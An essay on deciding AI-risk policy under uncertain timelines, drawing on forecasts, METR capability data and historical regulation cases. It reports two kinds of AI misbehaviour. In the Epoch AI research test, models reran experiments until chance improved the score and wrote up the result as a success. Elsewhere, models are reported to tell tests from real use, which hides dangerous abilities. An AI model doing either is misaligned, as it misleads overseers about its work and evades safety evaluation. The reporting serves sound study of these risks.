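# Deciding how to act on AI risk when its timing is uncertain and its benefits and harms are linked

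## The decision and the two difficulties

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term this way for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation that was about to make the dangers of AI one of its priorities. Under Karnofsky's more concrete test, AI would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology of that importance, or if it could perform, at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. Transformative AI need not think like a person or be good at everything, so the term is broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence,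 a machine that far outdoes people in nearly every field.

A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. It is better to give a probability for each period, say 20% before 2030, 40% in the 2030s, and 40% for later or never, than to name a single year. Catastrophe means irreversible harm on the scale of human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. A cyberattack that closes hospitals for a week is a disaster, but not a catastrophe in this sense. Restraint means deliberately slowing, pausing or forgoing some AI development or deployment.

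Three choices depend on these ideas. Foundations, science agencies and companies choose which research to fund. Legislators and regulators choose what to regulate, from the sale of chips to the testing of new models. Governments and AI developers choose whether to slow down. All of them must choose without knowing when the risk will arrive, and most want much of what the technology offers.

### A measure can suit one date and fail at another

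The first difficulty is that measures suited to advanced AI arriving in three years may be useless or harmful if it arrives in thirty, and vice versa.

The American export controls on advanced chips, introduced in October 2022, are a real example of a policy whose value depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives soon, the controls limit China's computing power when it matters. But the philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), points out that by 2035 they may well have backfired, because they give China a reason to build its own chip industry and thirteen years to improve it. According to Ord, the White House recognized this possibility when drafting the controls but was thinking of shorter timelines.

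Slow projects have the opposite problem. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years, from plan to readership, to have a real effect, so a book begun today would not help if transformative AI arrived in three years. Public institutions can take even longer. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that better unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work. A measure's lead time is the time between deciding on it and its taking effect. If the lead time is longer than the wait for transformative AI, the measure will not protect anyone when the AI arrives.

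The expected value of a measure is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chip embargo is worth +10 if transformative AI arrives in three years and −5 if it arrives in thirty, while a programme to train safety researchers is worth 0 in the first case and +20 in the second. Someone who thinks the two dates equally likely should value the embargo at 2.5 and the programme at 10. Someone who gives the early date an 80% probability should value them at 7 and 4. The embargo is the better choice only if the probability of the early date is above about 71%, and below about 33% it is expected to do more harm than good. Two people who agree on what each measure is worth in each case can therefore recommend different measures because they disagree about the timing.

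A wrong guess about the date does less harm if the measure is reversible. An irreversible choice is one that nobody can undo, or only with great difficulty, once new information comes. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) is almost completely irreversible, because anyone can then copy them. Suppose publication brings a gain of 10 with probability 80% and a loss of 100 with probability 20%. Its expected value is −12. If the developer could instead limit the loss to 5 by withdrawing the model as soon as trouble appeared, the expected value would be +7. The extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

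### Lowering the danger can remove the benefit

The second difficulty is that measures that lower the danger from AI may also remove benefits, including protection from other dangers. This difficulty would exist even if everyone knew when the danger would arrive.

Software security is the clearest example of linked benefits and harms. A model that finds flaws in programs helps both attackers and the defenders who patch those flaws, and a rule that keeps it from one group will often keep it from the other. An ability that can be used to protect or to harm is called a dual-use capability. Sarma and colleagues list "constraints that cripple defensive applications of current AI tools" among the harms of premature or badly designed regulation.

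Analysts compare dangers by their hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 2% a year adds up to about 18% over ten years and 45% over thirty. Suppose that the yearly hazard of a severe pandemic is 2%, and that vaccines designed with AI would halve it. Delaying those vaccines by ten years would raise the chance of such a pandemic in that decade from about 10% to about 18%. Anyone who proposes the delay to avoid an AI catastrophe has to weigh that increase against any reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

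Some measures can reduce the harms of AI while giving up few of its benefits. For example, an emergency switch that cuts the power to a data centre doesn't deprive anyone of medicines developed with AI unless someone uses it. Restraint usually does give up benefits, because it works by withholding capabilities.

### Why the two are worse together

Either difficulty alone would be manageable. If everybody knew the date, people could weigh a known wait against the danger and argue about how large the danger is. If precautions didn't reduce AI's benefits, people could adopt them all today and keep them for as long as necessary. Neither approach is possible when the date is unknown and precautions reduce the benefits.

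The reason is that the harm from delay starts on the first day and grows with the wait, while the danger avoided has an unknown date and an unknown size. The harm from delay consists of the deaths, suffering and lost gains that come from getting AI's benefits later. Suppose a restraint causes 1 unit of harm for each year it lasts, and prevents an expected loss of 10 only if it is still in force when transformative AI arrives. Its net value is +7 if AI arrives in three years and −20 if AI arrives in thirty. If a government loses patience and lifts the restraint after five years, before AI has arrived, it has caused 5 units of harm and prevented no loss. But if the loss prevented is 100 instead of 10, even the thirty-year restraint has a net value of +70. Whether the restraint is worthwhile therefore depends on both unknowns, the arrival date and the size of the loss prevented.

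The harm from delay is only partly certain. People are dying now of diseases that better medicine could cure, but we can only forecast how many of them AI would save, and how soon. This harm is also hard to see. Sarma and colleagues note that the harm from failing to prepare is vivid and easy to blame on someone, whereas the harm from regulating too early is diffuse and appears late, and nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. Officials who fear blame may therefore lean towards precaution regardless of which harm is larger, though competition between developers works against precaution.

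Waiting for better numbers also carries risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers will probably face hard choices before the risks are clear, and waiting for more evidence could leave society exposed.

### How the problem arose

In 2016 most people who thought about transformative AI expected it to be decades away. John Holdren and Megan Smith, science and technology advisers to President Obama, wrote in the cover letter to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that broad machine intelligence at or above the human level was "very unlikely" within twenty years. On this subject, the council wanted the government to do little more than watch the field for early warning of important changes. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), by the Machine Intelligence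 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the council's assessment that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

Five months earlier Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, while conceding that this was very hard to establish. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because transformative AI is the wider concept and many people would call a 10% chance unlikely. The disagreement was at least as much about how to respond to a small chance, which Open Philanthropy saw as a reason for a major programme of grants and the council as a reason to carry on with nearer concerns.

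In the same year Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, then at Oxford, wrote the first version of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2020), on what good policy would look like if superintelligence came this century. They assume that it will, without arguing for it, and they don't choose a moral theory. Instead they use what they call a "vector field" approach, asking in which direction the prospect of superintelligence should move people from their current views. One such question is whether people should give economic equality more weight than they do now, or think of it differently, in a world with superintelligence.

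The answers form a list of aims, and the first two show the second difficulty. One is "expeditious progress", which means a high probability of eventually reaching safe superintelligence, together with progress fast enough to make useful products widely available in good time. The other is AI safety, which includes a generally cautious approach while the first such systems emerge. Bostrom and colleagues include speed because superintelligence might soon lead to medicine that all but removes ageing as a cause of death. For people who care a great deal about their own or their family's survival, the appeal of a path may therefore depend on whether it is fast enough to save them. They add in a footnote that somebody who discounts the future heavily might prefer superintelligence to wait until they are close to death, because its arrival could bring a brief period of raised risk. They leave each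 actor to decide, according to its values, how much weight to put on reaching the benefits soon rather than eventually.

They also noted that well-considered international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to build, so they wanted either the capacity to make decisions very fast or the capacity to moderate the pace of AI itself. They left concrete proposals to others.

In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had money to spend on good policy but could not tell which policies were good. Tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or they might push development towards states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might help, because growing economies make for more cooperative politics, or hurt, because it leaves less time to prepare. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", meaning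 doubt about whether reaching a goal would be good or bad, on top of the usual doubt about whether anyone can reach it. It can sharply reduce a grant's expected value. In Muehlhauser's example, a grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing roughly nothing has an expected value of 40. If the 60% is instead split into a 30% chance of roughly nothing and a 30% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 10.

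Specialists shared the doubt. In late 2022, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed people with knowledge of the field, giving "limited strategic clarity" as its reason. Of the 229 people invited to take its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, 107 replied. The questions included how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals.

Most of the proposals in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) concern frontier models, the most capable general systems, and the chips that train them. Muehlhauser suggests that the United States control exports of these models, require security features on advanced chips, track those chips, and license both large chip clusters and frontier model development. Developers would have to protect their models against theft, submit them to testing that includes an independent audit, and report certain incidents. They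 would also face clearer liability for harm. Muehlhauser would fund research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), interpretability (understanding how they work inside) and evaluation, and separately fund research on defensive information security. He also suggests an antitrust exemption that lets rival companies cooperate on safety, and a means of shutting down large clusters quickly.

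Muehlhauser cautioned that none of the twelve ideas had received enough scrutiny or was ready to put into law, and that any of them could turn out "net-negative" even if the general picture behind them was right. The post "isn't intended to (and shouldn't) convince anyone". Muehlhauser thought that the United States generally regulates too much and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation, but still favoured ambitious AI regulation because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

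Two omissions from Muehlhauser's list show both difficulties. The first is subsidies for American chipmaking and AI research, which had seemed mildly good to Muehlhauser a year before. By 2023 they seemed mildly harmful, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, though Muehlhauser added that "more analysis could flip me back". The list also omits rules that would only slow AI down. Muehlhauser thought it more important to create the ability to slow progress later, in the most dangerous period, than to slow it immediately. That preference is sensible if the dangerous period is some way off and people will recognise it when it comes, but it looks much weaker if the period has already begun.

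The choices have not become easy since. Marsh reports in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that some proposals look great at first glance but fail once one traces their effects through a concrete scenario. The expected date of AGI has changed the most. Toner (2025) recalls in *'Long' Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short* that claiming anything like human-level AI might come before 2050 used to be bold, and that the 2016 case for even a 10% chance within twenty years ran to 8,500 words. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now put their central estimates for AGI in the 2030s.

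## How uncertain the arrival date is

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, that the real date could be much earlier or later than a central estimate in the 2030s, because there isn't enough evidence to estimate it precisely. He would rather people held a broad timeline, which spreads its probability over decades, than argue for a short or long one, as most debates do.

Informed people disagree widely about the arrival date, and most of them are also very unsure of their own forecasts. A planner with no special reason to think they can forecast better than all these people should therefore be very unsure too.

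Ord cares about the date mainly as a deadline, since most plans need to produce results before it. Ord counts AI as transformative once it could take over the world if its aims were wrong and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This definition is more specific than a comparison with the industrial revolution. Ord gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2038. The 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance on each side. In July, when recording the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

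### Informed people disagree

Ord's essay gives two forecasts that are far apart. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thought the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

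Part of that gap comes from the wording, because a datacentre full of geniuses could exist for years before it took over every remote job. But people also disagree when they answer the same question. In 2023 Erdil, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were very different.

Both sides have shortened their forecasts, so neither can be accused of ignoring the evidence. According to Toner's essay on "long" timelines, as Ord relays it, people with short timelines before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 thought advanced AI might be 10 to 20 years away, and wanted to start work because preparation could take that long. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30 years and thought it was too early to work on controlling it. Now people with short timelines expect it within five years, and many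 with long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over a five-year period.

According to Ord, anyone who holds a narrow range despite this disagreement must think their equally informed peers are very unlikely to have better judgment than they do, when in fact the peers' judgment is better half the time. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and another gives 10%. A planner who finds them equally credible should settle at about 40%, and so has to prepare for both possibilities.

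### Some forecasters have better evidence

Forecasters may not be equally credible, but one reader who replied to Forethought's essay says that deferring to other experts barely changes their estimate of a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years. Deference makes the reader's distribution a bit wider and its median later, but it also raises the chance of a very early date.

Trusting one forecaster more than another changes the average forecast more than it changes the width. If the planner trusts the bolder of two forecasters three times as much as the other, the chance of arrival before 2030 rises from 40% to 55%, which still leaves a 45% chance of a later date. Relying on one person produces a narrow forecast only if that person's own forecast is narrow.

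People inside AI companies have better evidence than outsiders, at least about their own progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must decide how far to trust conclusions they can't fully check. The evidence wasn't decisive even for the people who saw it. Much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about how to put it together.

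Track records don't identify a best forecaster either. Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that real progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

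A member of METR's staff seemed to err in the other direction, by forecasting that AI agents would succeed about half the time on 24-hour software tasks at the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* withdraws that forecast as too low because in February the model Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. But in November METR found that the best public models succeeded half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. Those tasks were new and harder, so the comparison is loose, but the withdrawn forecast now looks fairly accurate.

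### Most forecasters are unsure themselves

Ord also argues that individual forecasts are wide, citing a 2023 Epoch AI summary of leading estimates in which every 80% interval spanned at least 50 years. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, and the combined forecasts had 80% intervals running from years to centuries.

The survey supports Ord's claim less than it seems to. A combined forecast can be wide because its contributors disagree, even if each of them is fairly sure, and Ord has already counted that disagreement. Amodei is informed and his forecast of "almost certainly" by 2030 is narrow, but Ord's claim is about most forecasters, so one exception doesn't refute it.

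Kokotajlo's forecast is better evidence, because he is a leading figure among people who expect powerful AI soon. Ord reports Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%, because the distribution has a long tail into later decades. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. His 80% interval for superintelligence is even wider, from 2027 to 2195, according to one of the replies to Forethought's essay.

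A single number can't summarize such a forecast. Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo told a policymaker "four years", almost everyone would take that to mean "between three and five" and miss the 10% chance of arrival within a year and the 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years.

Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential terms. There is a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after and 24% in all later ones. The next term is the most likely, but there is a 65% chance that the AI arrives in another. A government that prepared only for 2029 to 2033 would have nothing ready if the AI came sooner, and might have outdated plans and no money left if it came later.

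Suppose a plan designed for the next term is worth 100 if AI arrives then and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 35. A more general plan, worth 70 if AI arrives in any of the first three terms, has an expected value of about 53. The general plan has the higher expected value as long as its payoff is more than 46% of the specialised plan's.

Planning for the most likely arrival date isn't a well-defined policy. The most likely year, 2028, is in the current presidential term, but the most likely term is the next one, so an official who planned by year would prepare for a different president than one who planned by term. Ord concludes that people should spread their work over several possible dates.

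### What tests of AI found in late 2026

Much more evidence has come in since Ord published the essay in March 2026. The most widely quoted measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who were among the METR researchers who introduced the measure, put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months.

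At the new rate, the horizon grows tenfold each year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old rate. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028 at the new rate and in mid-2030 at the old one.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the recorded times people took on the tasks, including errors from failed attempts, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, but at the current rate such an error would move a projected date by only about four months. The doubling time could also change if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

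*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the growth in time horizons since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, so this flaw in the measure can't explain it.

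It is much less clear what the horizon implies for transformative AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite one would. The tasks used to measure the horizon are also tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, took the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, as projected from METR's data, and compared it with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The projected lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If the gap stayed at 33 times, AI's performance on real work would lag the projections by about 18 months, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer.

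METR's own tests of judgment support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results did not surprise the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who expects the pace of AI's effects to depend more on institutions than on capability.

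In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a research discovery by itself. It gave each of two models 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to find a new way to train AI, then compared the results with those of a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Adjusted for how much it slowed training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups implied success.

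Owen and Bye then tried newer models that had probably learned of the human method in training, and these did not fully match it either. They conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still obstacles. One task built around one paper can't measure how far off automation is, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". But the result is evidence against treating METR's trend as a direct measure of the ability to do research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on everyday office work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

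These failures are compatible with rapid progress inside the companies, since AI can speed up a team of researchers without being able to replace them. METR assessed the speed of Anthropic's whole team. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding, which was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

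### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Kokotajlo's forecast had already changed after Ord described it, and the assessment of Anthropic changed it again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their median dates for AI that matches top experts about a year and a half earlier. In August they reported little further change and felt somewhat more confident. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November was then less than 4%.

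That is roughly the speed-up that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's assessment. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The distribution Ord reported, with its 27% chance by 2028, is therefore out of date. The new one is narrower but still leaves at least a 35% chance that such AI comes in 2028 or later.

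Others drew more cautious conclusions from the same assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow that acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

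Four other forecasts from autumn 2026 each refer to a different milestone. *It's Soon* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. He sets a high standard for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities, and suggests testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

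Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, provisionally estimates a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026). Minimal AGI is roughly a machine that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's sudden success in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

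Erdil remains the most sceptical of the four, with a median of 2040 for full automation. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI will improve itself fast enough to become better than any human expert.

Averaging these dates would be a mistake because they refer to different milestones. Legg's machine could exist for years before Patel's, and full automation requires more than either. Much of the apparent gap between Legg and Erdil may arise because Legg's date is for a machine with an ordinary person's abilities, while Erdil's is for automating an entire economy's work. Real disagreement remains, since Patel expects AI to match experts in every field by 2030 and Erdil thinks AI better than any expert is unlikely before 2029. Still, a forecaster with a median of 2040 who gives a one-in-five chance of something so drastic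 within little more than two years has the kind of wide distribution that Ord recommends.

Ord's own milestone can be criticized as vague. One reply to Forethought's essay predicts that people will argue for years about whether AI "could take over from humanity", much as they already argue about AGI. Ord accepts this, but responds that a precise milestone can measure the wrong thing. A forecast for replacing 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on how hard the last 1% are to replace, and some of those may stay with people only because a human must be legally responsible. Planners want to know when it will be too late to act, and no precise test measures that.

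### Two errors about an unknown date

One mistake Ord warns policymakers against is responding to uncertainty by picking whichever credible date suits them. A minister who dislikes regulation can cite Erdil and assume 2040, while a minister who wants emergency powers can cite Kokotajlo and assume 2027, and both can truthfully say that an expert supports them. Ord compares them to the mayor of a town beside a volcano who is told of a 20% chance of an eruption next year, and carries on as if there will be none because the experts also find that credible. If evacuating the town does 1 unit of harm and an eruption with the residents still there does 50, carrying on has an expected harm of 10 units, ten times that of evacuating.

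The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty clears. Ord thinks it is "very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us", and that only crude, hurried responses will be possible by then.

If Ord meant that waiting teaches people nothing, the history of forecasts since 2020 seems to contradict him. The average date forecast on Metaculus moved about 40 years earlier between 2020 and 2026, so a government that decided in 2020 to revisit the question in 2026 would have learned a great deal before transformative AI arrived.

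A forecast can change a lot without becoming much more certain. By waiting, the government would have learned that AI was probably much closer than it had thought, but it would still have had to choose between experts whose dates ranged from 2027 to 2040. It would also have lost six years of preparation.

Waiting can even make the date less certain. Take the distribution that Ord reports for Kokotajlo, and suppose the current presidential term ends without the AI arriving and without any other news. Scaling the remaining 72% up to 100% gives the next term 49%, the one after it 18% and all later terms 33%. If the next term ends the same way, the term after that has a 35% chance and all later terms have 65%. An official who waited until January 2033 would know that the AI hadn't arrived yet, but would have less idea than before of when it would. At the start of the wait, there would have been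 a 63% chance of the AI arriving before it ended.

People who make full use of their evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Someone who gives a 50% chance today but fully expects to give 80% next year should already be above 50%. Forecasts have mostly moved earlier since 2020, which suggests that many people responded too slowly, and Mowshowitz says this about those who changed their minds in November. But Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later after 2023 and then earlier again in 2026. A planner who expects timelines to keep shortening should adopt a shorter one now.

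So Ord is right about the exact date but too pessimistic about early warning. METR's assessment of Anthropic may be such a warning. If Lifland and colleagues have read it correctly, it came about a year before the first superhuman AI researcher, which is enough time to issue an emergency order but not to set up a new institution. If they are wrong, no such researcher will exist by the end of 2027, and the question will stay open.

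Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development down. Governments and companies can change the date, so a forecast made for them can't assume it is fixed. Mowshowitz concludes from this uncertainty that a plan is useful only if it can be carried out by 2027 and includes a fallback in case the predicted AI hasn't arrived by then.

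## Acting before or after the evidence

Planners who can't know when transformative AI will arrive must still decide how much they need to know about its dangers before acting. David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change while it is new, but people don't yet know what it will do to society, and by the time they do, it has become hard to change.

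Collingridge summarized this idea by writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but once people see the need, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". The technology critic Evgeny Morozov quoted this summary when he chose the idea for Edge's 2012 collection *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause. By the time everyone could see the smog, whole cities depended on driving. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the loss of control to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. Such groups are forming quickly around AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, at least 700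 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

Collingridge recommended decisions that people can reverse or correct, so that they keep some control after a technology has spread. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

### Slow laws and slow proof

Collingridge's dilemma differs from the pacing problem, which is that technology often changes too fast for laws to keep up. A parliament that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still wouldn't have known what laws cars would need. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) think the pacing problem is worse for AI because even the people who build a system may not know at first what it can do.

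Governments also face an evidence dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", but a government that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, this one can arise even when a technology stays easy to change. If a regulator could switch off any AI model at any moment, at no cost, Collingridge's dilemma would disappear because control would never weaken. But a model might still help somebody release a dangerous pathogen before any test had shown that it could.

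Evidence about AI comes slowly, partly because developers have commercial reasons to withhold information. Tests before release have also become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed. Several developers faced the evidence dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards without waiting for proof.

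### A law that came too early, and restraint that aged well

Winter and Bullock give the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of regulating too early. Record companies were alarmed that digital tape recorders could make near-perfect copies of music, and copies of those copies. The Act required digital audio recorders to include a system that let people copy an original but not a copy. It also required manufacturers and importers to pay royalties of 2% on each device, up to a maximum, and 3% on blank tapes and discs.

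These rules applied only to machines designed or marketed mainly for recording music, which left out personal computers. Then the MP3 format shrank music files to about a twelfth of their size, and people began copying music on computers and sending it over the internet. In 1998 record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, for ignoring the Act. A lower court had worried that exempting computers would make the law ineffective, because anyone could avoid it by passing music through a hard drive. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999), the appeal court accepted that this might be true but found that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole", and that the Rio was therefore legal.

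Royalties under the Act peaked at $5.2 million in 2000. The record industry estimated that it lost $300 million a year to older kinds of piracy alone.

The personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Winter and Bullock are only partly right to blame bad prediction, because the Senate report quoted by O'Scannlain shows that legislators knew computers could record music and exempted them anyway. The legislators seem to have missed how important computers would become for copying. The Act came late for tape recorders, which shops in Japan had sold since 1987 while American companies fought over the terms. A law that covered copying on any machine might have lasted longer, but it would have forced copy controls onto every personal computer.

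The Clinton White House took the opposite approach to the internet. Its framework for electronic commerce, published in July 1997, warned that attempts to regulate online business "are likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially if they were written for a specific technology. The White House wanted private companies to lead and governments to provide a simple, predictable legal environment. It preferred to watch experiments with electronic payments case by case, but accepted that the government might later have to protect consumers. Still, the government had helped to pay for the early internet and was working on copyright treaties and common rules for online contracts.

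Congress had already passed the best-known law taking this approach in 1996. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Goldman (2026), in *Reflections on Section 230’s Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary*, credits it with helping to create the internet where people mainly talk to each other. Winter and Bullock think the hands-off approach has held up better than the 1992 Act, and for commerce and conversation it clearly has.

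The law has held up less well as the companies have grown. Legal scholars quoted in Daily Journal's *The law that built the internet and continues to test the courts* (2026) argue that a law meant to protect new platforms is now a weapon for dominant ones, while attempts to reform it stall despite support from both parties. This is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies have appealed, and thousands of similar lawsuits are pending.

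In 1996, nobody could have written a sensible rule about autoplay videos, so the verdict doesn't show that Congress should have regulated social media then. But Congress could have given Section 230 an expiry date, which would have forced a later Congress to reconsider it. This would have created some uncertainty for new companies.

### Nuclear power and cigarettes

Nuclear power is a contested case because too little regulation could cause accidents, while too much could leave people breathing coal smoke. Winter and Bullock think barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

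*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, a working paper, gives a much larger estimate. It finds that construction delays in democracies slowed the growth of nuclear power after the 1986 disaster. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, the paper estimates that the world built 389 fewer plants over 38 years, and that democracies lost more than 318 million years of life to the extra pollution. If each pollution death takes away ten years of life, that is about 32 million deaths, perhaps a hundred times Winter and Bullock's figure.

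The larger number depends on assuming that construction would otherwise have continued on its earlier trend. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors in 1978, eight years before Chernobyl, so at least some of the slowdown had other causes. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* rejects the claim that the accident killed nuclear power but agrees that nuclear power has been safer than coal. It cites a National Research Council study which found that replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra early deaths a year. Over 38 years, a few thousand deaths a year would add up to the hundreds of thousands that Winter and Bullock suggest.

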